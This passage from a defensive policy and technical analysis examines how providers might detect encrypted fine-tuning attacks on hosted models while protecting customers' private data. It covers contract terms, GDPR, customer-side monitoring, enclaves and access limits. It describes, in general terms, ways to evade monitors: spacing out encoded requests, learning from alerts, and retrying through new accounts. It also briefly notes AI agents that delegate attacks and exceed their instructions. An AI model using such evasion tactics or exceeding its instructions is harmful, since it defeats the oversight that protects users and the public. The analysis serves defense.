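Customers with sensitive data may also be more likely than others to trigger false alarms. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations, and a hospital might replace names with codes before uploading them, which would make the file look more like a cipher. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs with 10 attacks, an auditing agent flagged about 100 honest customers to find about 6 attackers. If each honest customer's file held 1,000 records and reviewers read them all, they would see 100,000 records. Reading 20 records per file would cut this to 2,000, but would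 probably miss an attack hidden in a few of the records.

### The terms compared

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the provider stores the training file | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it | Until the job ends |
| Do automated checks read it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for Anthropic's models |
| May staff read it? | Yes, for purposes that include investigating abuse | Not stated; the human review terms cover prompts and answers | Not stated; the human review terms cover prompts and answers |
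| May the provider train its own general models on it? | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission | No |
| Exemptions for approved customers | Content stays out of abuse logs; zero data retention does not cover fine-tuning | No storage or human review of prompts and answers for abuse monitoring | Zero data retention for prompts and answers on some models that otherwise require storage |
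| Who may use the fine-tuned model? | The customer | The customer | The customer and accounts it authorizes |
| Date of terms | Services agreement: May 2025 version; data addendum: January 2026; retention terms: September 2026 or later | October 2025 | Training data: undated; prompts and answers: September 2026 or later |

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but its terms still apply to the files and models it holds. OpenAI stores training files and their associated jobs until the customer deletes them, though customers can set files to expire automatically. It also keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain customers' content, normally for up to 30 days.

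Approved customers can choose one of two exemptions from these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out, apart from rare cases involving images and files. Zero data retention does this too, and for the services it covers, OpenAI also stops storing prompts and answers after processing them. It does not cover fine-tuning, so a hospital with zero data retention could leave no stored record of its everyday requests while its training file remained on OpenAI's machines.

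OpenAI's services agreement gives it fairly broad permission to investigate. The May 2025 version allows OpenAI to use customers' content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, captured a fuller statement in July 2026. In it, OpenAI says it gives access to stored business data only to specialized contractors and to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance.

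Customers get firmer promises about reuse. OpenAI (2026) commits to keeping each custom model for the customer's use alone. By default, OpenAI does not use business customers' data to help train or evaluate future models, but an organization can choose to share its fine-tuning data for these purposes.

Microsoft keeps training data in the customer's Azure account, in the same geographic area as the customer's Foundry service. It encrypts the data, and the customer can add its own encryption key. Microsoft does not pass the data to the model's developer, so OpenAI does not see the files customers use to fine-tune its models through Foundry. However, features in preview, such as the fine-tuning safety check, may follow different privacy terms.

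Microsoft describes human review in detail, but only for the prompts and answers of models in use. When its systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample of a customer's traffic, and an AI model usually reviews it first. Human reviewers can see only content that has been flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. They use secured computers to look up individual requests, need a manager's approval each time, and must be located in the European Economic Area if the model is deployed there. Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring are exempt from both storage and human review of their prompts and answers, though automated review may continue. In a 2025 version of its abuse monitoring documentation, Microsoft warned that detection may be less accurate without human review.

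Amazon has the strictest rule on storage. It uses the training data only for the customer's fine-tuning job and does not store it after the job is complete. Automated checks can still read the data during the job. Amazon's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* describes an error that appears when automated tests flag a job for material that may be inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. Amazon tells these customers to check their dataset against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem continues.

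### Narrower exemptions for the newest models

AWS said in an earlier version of its documentation that its abuse detection for models in use was fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. It also said that its classifiers might run on fine-tuned models.

The current terms depend on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic, for automated analysis. Some large customers are exempt for the two Claude models until the end of 2026. Amazon does not share the stored content with the models' developers.

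A customer can still refuse retention, but will lose access to some models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 from accounts set to zero retention. The same customer can use Claude Opus 4.8, which does not require retention.

OpenAI can similarly withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Under another arrangement, it stores encrypted content but does not let people review it unless the law requires it.

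These changes concern prompts and answers, so they do not give Amazon or OpenAI a new right to read training files. But they do affect the chance of catching an encrypted attack when the attacker uses the model. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), existing safety systems compatible with zero data retention assess each interaction separately, while some serious risks may be visible only across several. Text filters that work this way are subject to the mathematical limit on per-item detection, because they cannot compare one request with the next. OpenAI is previewing a system meant to address this limitation.

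### Acting on the customer's instructions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer such as a hospital is usually the controller and the provider is the processor. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions unless EU or national law requires something else.

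OpenAI (2025) accepts the role of processor in a data processing addendum that took effect in January 2026. The addendum defines the customer's instructions to include the addendum itself, the services agreement, any order form and the settings the customer chooses. Because the services agreement permits OpenAI to use content to prevent abuse, OpenAI could argue that every customer has instructed it to run security checks.

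Amazon relies on a more explicit version of this idea for prompts and answers. AWS says that a customer who selects the human review setting is "explicitly instructing us to retain your inputs and outputs" for that review. This choice is easier to defend as an instruction than a general contract clause that few people at the hospital have read. However, customers must select the setting to use certain models, so the choice may not be very free.

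The argument from instructions is strongest for an automated check on the hospital's own job. It is weaker if investigators compare the hospital's file with other customers' files to find a network of attackers, because the provider is then pursuing its own purpose. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes of processing counts as a controller for that work. It would need its own legal basis and, for health data, would have to meet a further condition. In the addendum, OpenAI commits to processing personal data only to deliver its services under the contract. A customer could read this as excluding a wider investigation, while OpenAI could point to the agreement's clause on preventing abuse.

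The GDPR also requires processors to keep personal data secure. This duty supports measures against theft and intrusion, but it is a weaker reason to search for encrypted attacks, because a model that answers harmful requests does not necessarily put personal data at risk.

The GDPR protects only personal data, and an attacker's file may not contain any. A biotechnology company's protein sequences may not either, although the company's contract would still protect them. But a provider that cannot read a file cannot be sure whether it contains personal data, so it is safer to assume that it might and begin with the least intrusive check. This is also consistent with the GDPR's principle of data minimization, under which organizations should use no more personal data than their purpose requires. An automated audit of every job, followed by human review of a few examples from flagged jobs, would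 be easier to justify than routine human reading.

The EU's AI Act gives providers a reason to look for attacks but doesn't specify how. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test those models adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what safety measures should withstand. Neither specifically requires providers to read customers' training files, and a provider could try to meet these requirements by making its models harder to corrupt or by restricting who can fine-tune them. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so the duty to reduce risks does not give providers general permission to inspect personal data.

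### Following up a suspicious job

Suppose an auditing agent gives the hospital's job a risk score of 9 because the file is full of unfamiliar abbreviations and the model answered a dangerous question about medication. A reviewer would want to see the training examples to tell whether the abbreviations are clinical shorthand or a code.

OpenAI's terms appear to allow a reviewer to open a customer's training file, since they permit the use of content to prevent abuse and staff access for abuse investigations. Microsoft's and Amazon's published rules on human review cover prompts and answers, so a reviewer there might need another basis for opening the file, such as the customer's consent.

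Asking the customer is often the simplest solution. The hospital could explain its abbreviations in a few minutes and might share an invented example that contains no patient data. AWS asks customers about their use of Bedrock when it detects possible violations, and may suspend those who do not respond. But asking would also warn an attacker, who could prepare a plausible explanation or delete the evidence. OpenAI has this problem even when it withdraws an exemption to investigate severe risks, because it promises to notify the customer in writing first.

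Providers may also have limited time for an audit, because an auditing agent needs the dataset as well as the fine-tuned model. Amazon stops storing the dataset when the job is complete, so it would have to audit the model before treating the job as complete. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the customer can delete the dataset as soon as training ends.

Suppose an attacker uploads a file to OpenAI on March 1 and deletes it on March 2. Any copy in the abuse monitoring logs would normally expire by the end of March. If researchers publish a way to recognize the attacker's cipher on April 15, OpenAI could no longer check the file, but it could still test the model, and an introspection adapter or a probe might help. On Bedrock, Amazon may be unable to test even the model. According to AWS, a customer who encrypted a model with its own key can revoke Amazon's access to the key, after which Bedrock cannot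 use the model, so revoking access would stop both the attack and the investigation.

OpenAI's contract lets it keep some evidence of abuse, but this exception is hard to apply to encrypted attacks. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, but it may keep abusive content if the law requires this or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The agreement defines abusive content as inputs or outputs that violate its restrictions, which include a ban on bypassing safety measures. Until someone deciphers an encrypted training file, OpenAI can only suspect that it meets this definition. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have to decode the file to establish its right to keep it, which might take longer than the deletion deadline allows. The rule for abuse monitoring logs is more flexible, because OpenAI may keep them beyond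 30 days whenever this is reasonably necessary to prevent harm, without first proving a violation.

Providers may need customers' permission to use their files to build better detectors. The CIFR probe and CANARY both need other fine-tuned models, and the most realistic ones would come from past customers. OpenAI's services agreement lets it use customers' content to prevent abuse, but not to develop or improve its services without their explicit agreement. Building a new abuse detector arguably counts as both. OpenAI would have a much better case for using an attacker's file than for using the hospital's letters as an example of harmless data. Customers who opt in to sharing could supply some legitimate examples, but hospitals and banks are unlikely to opt in, and their unusual files are the ones a detector most needs to be trained not to flag.

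Sharing the file is harder still, because OpenAI treats customers' content as confidential. It may disclose the content only to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it and have a duty to protect it, or where the law requires disclosure. Once OpenAI has suspended or terminated a customer's access, it may share information related to abusive content more widely if this is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Under this exception, it could probably describe a new cipher to other providers without passing on the customer's text. While it is still investigating, it is less free to ask them whether they have seen the same cipher.

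The problem is worse when one company develops a model and another hosts it. AWS's *Data protection* says that model developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers, and Microsoft likewise does not share customers' training data with OpenAI. This keeps the hospital's records from spreading to another company. It also means that if someone attacks an OpenAI model through Microsoft's service, OpenAI's staff, who know the model best, cannot examine the training file unless the customer or the law allows it.

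## Monitoring data that stays under the customer's control

Since November 23, 2026, Anthropic has let some business customers store their own conversations with its Claude models while automated software checks the stored copies for misuse. Anthropic built this public beta, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), to monitor models in use rather than fine-tuning jobs, but a similar design might let a provider check training data that its staff cannot read.

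### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep customers' prompts to its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and the models' answers for 30 days. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a reason much like OpenAI's, that some misuse shows up only across several sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

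Many banks and other regulated companies accepted this argument but still found the models difficult to use. Letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts. EFS keeps the 30-day record but moves it to the customer's cloud account:

1. An employee or a program sends a request to Claude. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still apply.
2. The prompt and answer go into the customer's storage, encrypted with a key that the customer controls. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies.
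3. Automated software scans the stored conversations for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or signs of a stolen credential.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a Safety Case. This alert gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious conversations, but not their text.
5. The customer's security team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only metadata.

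*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) is the source for the last two steps. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) adds that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. Neither company's staff can read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers.

The customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly either. *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports, citing the product documentation, that the records are in a protected format and may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. A reviewer presumably uses the ID numbers to find the conversations in the company's own logs.

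OpenAI has tested a comparable system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Customers can store the data themselves or have OpenAI store it under keys they control. Google stores some abuse logs in the customer's environment, but whether its staff may read flagged prompts depends on the contract. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* exempts customers with a Cloud Master Agreement from human review but permits it for customers on Google's online terms.

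### What fine-tuning jobs would require

Anthropic's announcement of EFS does not mention fine-tuning. According to Exame's account of the documentation, EFS covers requests sent through Anthropic's Messages API, the standard interface to Claude, but does not automatically cover uploaded files. There is therefore no sign that EFS would protect or check a training file.

Requests to a fine-tuned model would be easier to add to the monitoring, since they look like any other requests. Monitoring over time could also help against a cipher, because a month of encoded requests gives an investigator much more text to decipher than a single request does.

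An attacker could respond by spacing out the requests. Anthropic says EFS examines a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how long the window is. If it covers the full 30 days of data that customers must keep, an attacker who sends one encoded request every 31 days would never have two in the same window. That attacker would get only about 12 answers a year, so the monitoring would still limit the harm.

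Training files raise more difficulties, starting with the customer's ability to delete or replace them. The provider could address this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint (often 32 bytes) that changes if any part of the file changes. The provider could not read a hospital's discharge letters from the hash alone, but it could later confirm that a file the hospital produced was the one it had trained on. If researchers later published a way to recognize a cipher used in fine-tuning attacks, the provider could ask for the file and check it. An attacker might claim to have lost the file, so the provider would have to allow use of the fine-tuned model only while the file remained available.

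An auditing agent also has to query the original and fine-tuned models, and a provider will not put copies of them in a customer's storage. The training examples would therefore have to be sent to the models during the audit, at least temporarily. The agent's report may quote a patient's letter, so it should also be kept in the customer's storage, and only the risk score should go to the provider.

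Separate storage makes it harder to compare data across customers. Suppose an attacker fails an audit with one account, edits the training file and tries again under another company's name. Software that can read only the second company's storage has no record of the first attempt. The provider could compare metadata, such as scores and the types of harm found, but these would rarely be distinctive enough to link the two files.

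If the ban on training classifiers with customers' data also applied to fine-tuning, the provider could not use the hospital's files to correct its detectors, and the hospital might trigger the same false alarm every time it submitted a job.

### When the reviewer is the attacker

EFS assumes that the people who review a Safety Case want to stop the misuse. This makes sense for the threats Anthropic describes, which include stolen credentials and AI agents that exceed their instructions. A bank's security team would want to investigate a stolen account, including one used to run an encrypted fine-tuning attack.

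But an attacker who opens an account to corrupt a model is also the customer, and would receive the alert. In the earlier example of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, an auditing agent flagged about 6 attackers and 100 honest customers. If they all reviewed their own jobs, both groups would report false alarms. The provider would learn nothing from these reports, because attacks would make up about 5% of the jobs reported as false alarms, the same share as among the flagged jobs.

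The alerts could help an attacker. A Safety Case identifies the suspicious conversations, so an attacker could see which encoded requests the software flagged and change the next ones. Microsoft's fine-tuning check reveals less because it reports only the categories that a file or model failed.

Anthropic's announcement does not directly address the problem of a dishonest reviewer, but several of the company's measures reduce it. Customers must apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form does not guarantee access. A large bank is less likely than an anonymous customer to be a front for an attacker. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets its own alert when the software finds a problem, although it cannot open the related data. Anthropic could notice that a customer keeps triggering and dismissing alerts, and then suspend the account or ask for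 evidence.

Companies that resell access to Claude are a different case, because their security teams may have no connection to the attacker. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe user profiles, introduced in October, which let such a company tell Anthropic which of its customers sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that one customer. A reseller of hosted fine-tuning could identify which customer submitted each job in the same way.

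For fine-tuning, the provider holds the model, so it has a stronger option than trusting the review. It could refuse to release any model with a high risk score until the customer gives an explanation that software can test. The hospital, for example, could supply a glossary of its abbreviations. An automated auditor would expand them throughout the file and check that the result reads as ordinary clinical notes. An attacker would find it hard to invent a glossary that turns a long encoded file into sensible notes. The test would not catch harmful content hidden in ordinary-looking text, which already reads sensibly without a glossary.

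If a customer could not explain their data, the provider could require a review by an outsider whom both sides trust, perhaps one already cleared to handle medical records. A person would again be reading the data, but only in those few cases.

### Running a check inside an enclave

EFS protects stored data, but the text must still be readable while Claude processes it and while the software scans it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during that processing. It uses a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to read the enclave's contents.

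An enclave can also prove which program it is running, through a process called remote attestation. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. A provider could use this to screen the hospital's file without reading it:

1. The provider publishes the hash of its screening program, and independent experts inspect the program.
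2. The provider loads the program into an enclave, and the processor signs the program's hash.
3. The hospital checks the signature and sends the key for its encrypted file to that enclave only.
4. The program decrypts the file, screens it and signs a result containing the file's hash and a risk score.
5. The provider trains on a file only if it has a signed result for that exact file and the score is low enough.

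The hospital knows which program read the letters, and the provider knows that the check ran. The hash prevents an attacker from submitting a clean file for screening and a different one for training.

Limiting the output to a score also limits how much can leak. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it can reveal at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits about a file that may hold millions. But a score alone gives an investigator almost no evidence. If the program also returned the ten most suspicious examples, the investigator could judge the flag properly but might be reading patients' records.

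The provider also needs to keep some of the design secret, because attackers could test files against a fully public detector until one passed. The provider could publish the part of the program that controls what leaves the enclave and load the detector's weights privately. The hospital could then verify that only a score leaves the enclave, without learning how the detector calculates it.

The enclave removes the encryption that the customer added for privacy, but it doesn't make an attacker's cipher easier to break. The attacker's examples are still encoded, so a content classifier that fails on encoded text outside an enclave will also fail inside one.

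### How much fits in an enclave

Screening a file with a small classifier is the most practical use of enclaves for this problem in 2026. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that enclaves on ordinary processors (CPUs) are widely available and that major cloud platforms support them. Support on the specialized chips that train large models is less consistent, and the paper describes running a large model's whole training process inside enclaves as impractical.

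Memory is much of the reason. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. With a common method, the total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes, before counting activations. Providers split this work across many chips, and every chip and connection between them would need protection. LoRA needs far less memory because only the adapter requires the extra storage, but the enclave would still have to hold all 140 gigabytes of original weights.

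If training runs outside an enclave, the provider's ordinary machines process the hospital's letters in readable form. Screening in an enclave would then keep the letters from the screening staff and their tools, but not entirely from the provider.

An auditing agent falls between screening and training. All three models (the original, the fine-tuned version and the agent) would have to run in enclaves to keep the customer's examples private. The first two can share most of their weights if the provider used LoRA, but the agent is itself a large model. OpenAI is working on a related problem for models in use, with an early (alpha) test of what Metz calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing.

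### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid decrypting the data. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In the long-established Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers, and cubing an encrypted number gives an encryption of three times the original.

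This is enough to run a simple probe. Suppose an activation is 2 and the probe calculates 3 × 2 − 3. The provider raises the encrypted 2 to the power 3, which gives an encrypted 6, then multiplies that by an encrypted −3. This gives the provider an encrypted 3 without revealing the activation.

Getting the activation takes the most computation, because it requires running the text through the model. Each layer includes steps that Paillier cannot perform, such as multiplying two encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes can perform any calculation, but they are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, which makes them too slow to train a large model commercially and probably too slow to audit one.

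The provider also has to ask the customer to decrypt the probe's score, because the customer holds the key. An attacker could report a harmless number, so the provider would need proof that the customer had decrypted the score honestly.

Zero-knowledge proofs can supply this kind of assurance by letting one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. A proof for a single decrypted score can take fairly little computation, but a proof for a whole language model takes much more. Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to generate a single token. At that rate, proving one 200-token answer would take 50 hours, and an audit may involve hundreds of answers.

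### Checking what the provider did

A hospital might also want to check the provider. The hospital cannot see the fine-tuned model's weights, so it has no direct way to tell whether the provider trained on the right file, substituted a cheaper model or added a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, published in March 2026, addresses this with a system called AFTUNE.

AFTUNE lets training run at full speed on ordinary hardware and checks samples of the work afterward. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks, including activations, gradients and weights, and gives the customer hashes of them during training. If the provider later changes the saved numbers, they will no longer match the hashes.

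After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave loads each one, repeats its calculations and compares the results with the saved numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer receives only the outcome, so the model's weights stay private. Because a block is a small part of the model, it fits in the enclave of an ordinary CPU.

Suppose a model has 80 layers and trains for 300 steps. If each block covers 4 layers and 3 steps, there are 20 × 100 = 2,000 blocks. If the provider cheated in 20 of them, checking 100 random blocks would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 would have about a 96% chance. If it cheated in only one block, checking 100 would have a 5% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues report that AFTUNE adds little to training time and that the checks have modest overhead.

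AFTUNE assumes an honest customer and a possibly dishonest provider, which is the reverse of an encrypted fine-tuning attack. It does not hide the training data from the provider or look for harmful examples. But a provider could use the same approach to prove that it had run a safety check as promised. It would save hashes of the check's steps and let the customer have some of those steps repeated in an enclave.

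AFTUNE could also conflict with defenses that change the training process, such as Antibody. A customer using AFTUNE to check that the provider followed the agreed training procedure would see an undisclosed defense as tampering. To avoid this, the provider would have to include the defense in the agreement, which would also reveal it to attackers.

A provider could run a probe on the saved activations to look for harmful content learned during training. But activations carry information about the text that produced them, so a hospital would have to protect them as carefully as its letters.

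### What each detection method has to read

Customers give up the least privacy when a provider uses its own questions or text to test only the finished model, but the provider then has no example of an attacker's encoding to test with.

The table shows what each method needs from a fine-tuning job. "Live traffic" means the requests and answers of the model in use.

| Method | Dataset | Fine-tuned model | Activations | Live traffic | Effect on privacy |
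|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload screening | Yes | No | No | No | Software reads every record; a small classifier could do this in an enclave |
| Standard test of the finished model | No | Yes | No | No | Needs no customer text, but answers may repeat training data |
| Text filter or separate monitoring model | No | No | No | Yes | Software reads each request and answer; comparing them over time requires storage |
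| Activation probe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads text only during processing and can return just a score |
| Auditing agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reads samples and summaries, and may quote records in its report |
| Introspection adapter | No | Yes | No | No | Works after the file is gone, but may describe confidential training |
| SAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Needs the file for a short training run and describes what the model learned |
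| SALVE | Yes | No | No | No | Reads the file many times; the recovered prompt may summarize private content |
| CANARY | Probably, for encoded attacks | Yes | Yes | No | Can use the provider's own prompts for harm in plain text |
| Activation differences on web text | No | Yes | Yes | No | Needs no customer text, but may reveal the subject of the training |
| Weight comparison with monitoring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Checks each request during use and needs other traffic to set a normal range |

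## OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning and limits on access

A provider can avoid much of the conflict over customers' training data by letting fewer customers fine-tune its models. OpenAI is going further and closing self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers upload a file and start a job themselves. It has not given safety as a reason, but the closure shows what restricting access can prevent and what honest customers lose as a result.

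### The timetable

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out three steps:

1. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model cannot start.
2. Since July 2, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot create new jobs.
3. From January 6, 2027, nobody can create new jobs, including active customers.

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the original models. These dates had not changed by mid-November, but the promise of continued use now offers customers much less. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with all fine-tuned versions of them, so a version trained on January 5 will work for nine days. It had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for retirement on October 23,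 2026. Together, the two rounds cover every model that OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide listed for fine-tuning in August.

The retirements matter for security because blocking new fine-tuning jobs does not disable harmful models that already exist. An attacker who completed an encrypted attack on GPT-4.1 in 2025 could use the resulting model until January 14, 2027. Until then, OpenAI still has to monitor fine-tuned models in use. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running, but OpenAI does not say whether this option covers fine-tuned models.

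### OpenAI's reason

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention misuse. One customer guesses in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI wants to save money, and another suspects in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it is short of computing power, but neither offers evidence.

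Prices support OpenAI's explanation. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 requests a day to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, each with 100 tokens of input and a 200-token answer. At the prices in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), this costs $37.50 a day for input and $300 for output. The customer could instead use GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and add 2,900 tokens of instructions and examples to each request. At the December prices in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), that would cost $30 for input and $10 for output. Luna also produces reasoning tokens before it answers, but its total output would have to be about 30 times as long for the two costs to be equal. The difference would be smaller with a smaller fine-tuned model, and the prompted model might not do the job as well.

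Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January retirements, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance concerns require it. OpenAI gives no reason in this case, so the short notice is not evidence that it was responding to fine-tuning attacks.

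### Where hosted fine-tuning remains

Other large providers have kept their services open, though often to fewer customers or on older models.

| Service | Models | Who can fine-tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for images | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Organizations that were fine-tuning these models by March 31, 2026; for GPT-4o, Microsoft promised training only until the end of September |
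| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Customers in more than 13 regions, as of April 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Customers who get through a gated release, as of May 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Enterprise customers, as of May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude | Enterprise customers, as of May 2026 |

The last two rows come from Sawers, who does not name the versions of Gemini and Claude. Since 2025, Microsoft has also offered fine-tuning of Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, according to Microsoft's *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry*.

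Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models. It plans to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI switches off its own. In April 2026, less than a month before OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers, Microsoft (2026) was making o4-mini available for training in more regions and at lower prices. Encrypted attacks on OpenAI's models therefore remain a risk after OpenAI's closure. Microsoft is now responsible for more of the work of preventing them, and it does not share customers' training files with OpenAI.

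The published attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 used OpenAI's own service, so they are weak evidence of how well Google's or Amazon's checks would work. The danger also depends on which Gemini and Claude models those companies let customers fine-tune, since an attacker gains much less from an old, small model than from a leading one.

### Limits on models and training methods

OpenAI limited which models customers could fine-tune long before it announced the closure. In August 2024, it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to developers on every paid tier, but its August 2026 guide lists no model from GPT-5 onward. Almost any paying customer could fine-tune a model during those two years, but the most capable models were increasingly unavailable. This kind of limit protects the models whose misuse would do the most harm, and OpenAI can apply it without judging individual customers.

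In May 2026, Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 at "gated GA", a general release with restricted access, for which customers normally have to apply. The training method also limits customers, because the model learns from its own answers rather than theirs. A grader scores these answers, and training strengthens the reasoning behind the high-scoring ones.

This may make it harder to teach a model a code, because the training can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows at least occasionally. But the customer still chooses the questions and designs the grader, so the provider would have to check both. The main studies of encrypted attacks used supervised fine-tuning, so there is too little evidence to assume that this method is safe.

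Limits on training settings are less disruptive. A provider can cap the size and number of updates, which helps defenses such as Antibody that weaken under long or aggressive training. It can also limit how many jobs an organization runs. A cap of three jobs a month would slow an attacker who revises a file after each failure, but it would also slow honest developers, since OpenAI advises them in its guide to test a model, adjust the data and repeat.

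### Identity checks and linked accounts

OpenAI barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, which stopped attackers from opening new accounts to do so. The rule is a crude defense because it selects customers by their history with the service, not their honesty. It shut out a company that wanted to fine-tune its first support assistant in June, but an attacker who had an active account, or had stolen the login to one, could continue.

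An identity check would be more selective. The provider could ask for a company registration, a named person and a payment method that matches both. It would then know whom to ban, and the risk of being traced would deter some attackers. But the check would not examine the training file, and an attacker with a convincing front company would pass.

Identity checks are most useful when they prevent repeated attempts. The auditing agent with the fullest set of tools missed about 44% of attacks, so an attacker who submits one job from each of three accounts has an 82% chance of getting at least one through if the results are independent. If the provider can link the accounts and bans the attacker after the first flag, the attacker succeeds only if the first job gets through, so the chance falls to 44%.

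If the provider does not link an attacker's identities, an attacker who loses one with every flagged job needs an average of about 2.3 identities for each success (1 ÷ 0.44). Identity checks therefore deter the attacker only if a new identity is expensive or slow to obtain.

A provider could link accounts by comparing payment details, company owners, login locations and training files. Comparing files is the most intrusive method, and it may mean the provider is no longer acting on its customers' instructions. Payment details are less sensitive, but an attacker can change them more easily.

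Access limits also affect later detectors. Suppose the new checks reduce the pool from 10,000 jobs, including 10 attacks, to 5,000 jobs, including 2 attacks. At a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the auditing agent would flag about 50 honest customers instead of 100, roughly halving reviewers' work. But only about one flag in 45 would be correct, compared with one in 19 before. Reviewers who see so few real attacks may start to dismiss the flags.

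### Approval by use case

A provider can also ask customers their purpose and approve only some uses. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Cyber, its most dangerous cybersecurity model. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company released the model in November 2026 to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorized security work such as penetration testing. It plans to extend access to all approved customers in that tier. The restriction covers use of the model, not fine-tuning, but a provider could screen training jobs the same way.

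A customer's stated purpose would give a detector useful context. A reviewer would expect long strings of letters from a biotechnology company that has registered to train a protein model, but would need an explanation for the same strings from an appliance company. This context could reduce false alarms for customers with unusual data, who otherwise suffer most from them. An attacker could claim a purpose that fits encoded text, or hide the harmful content in ordinary-looking text that fits almost any purpose.

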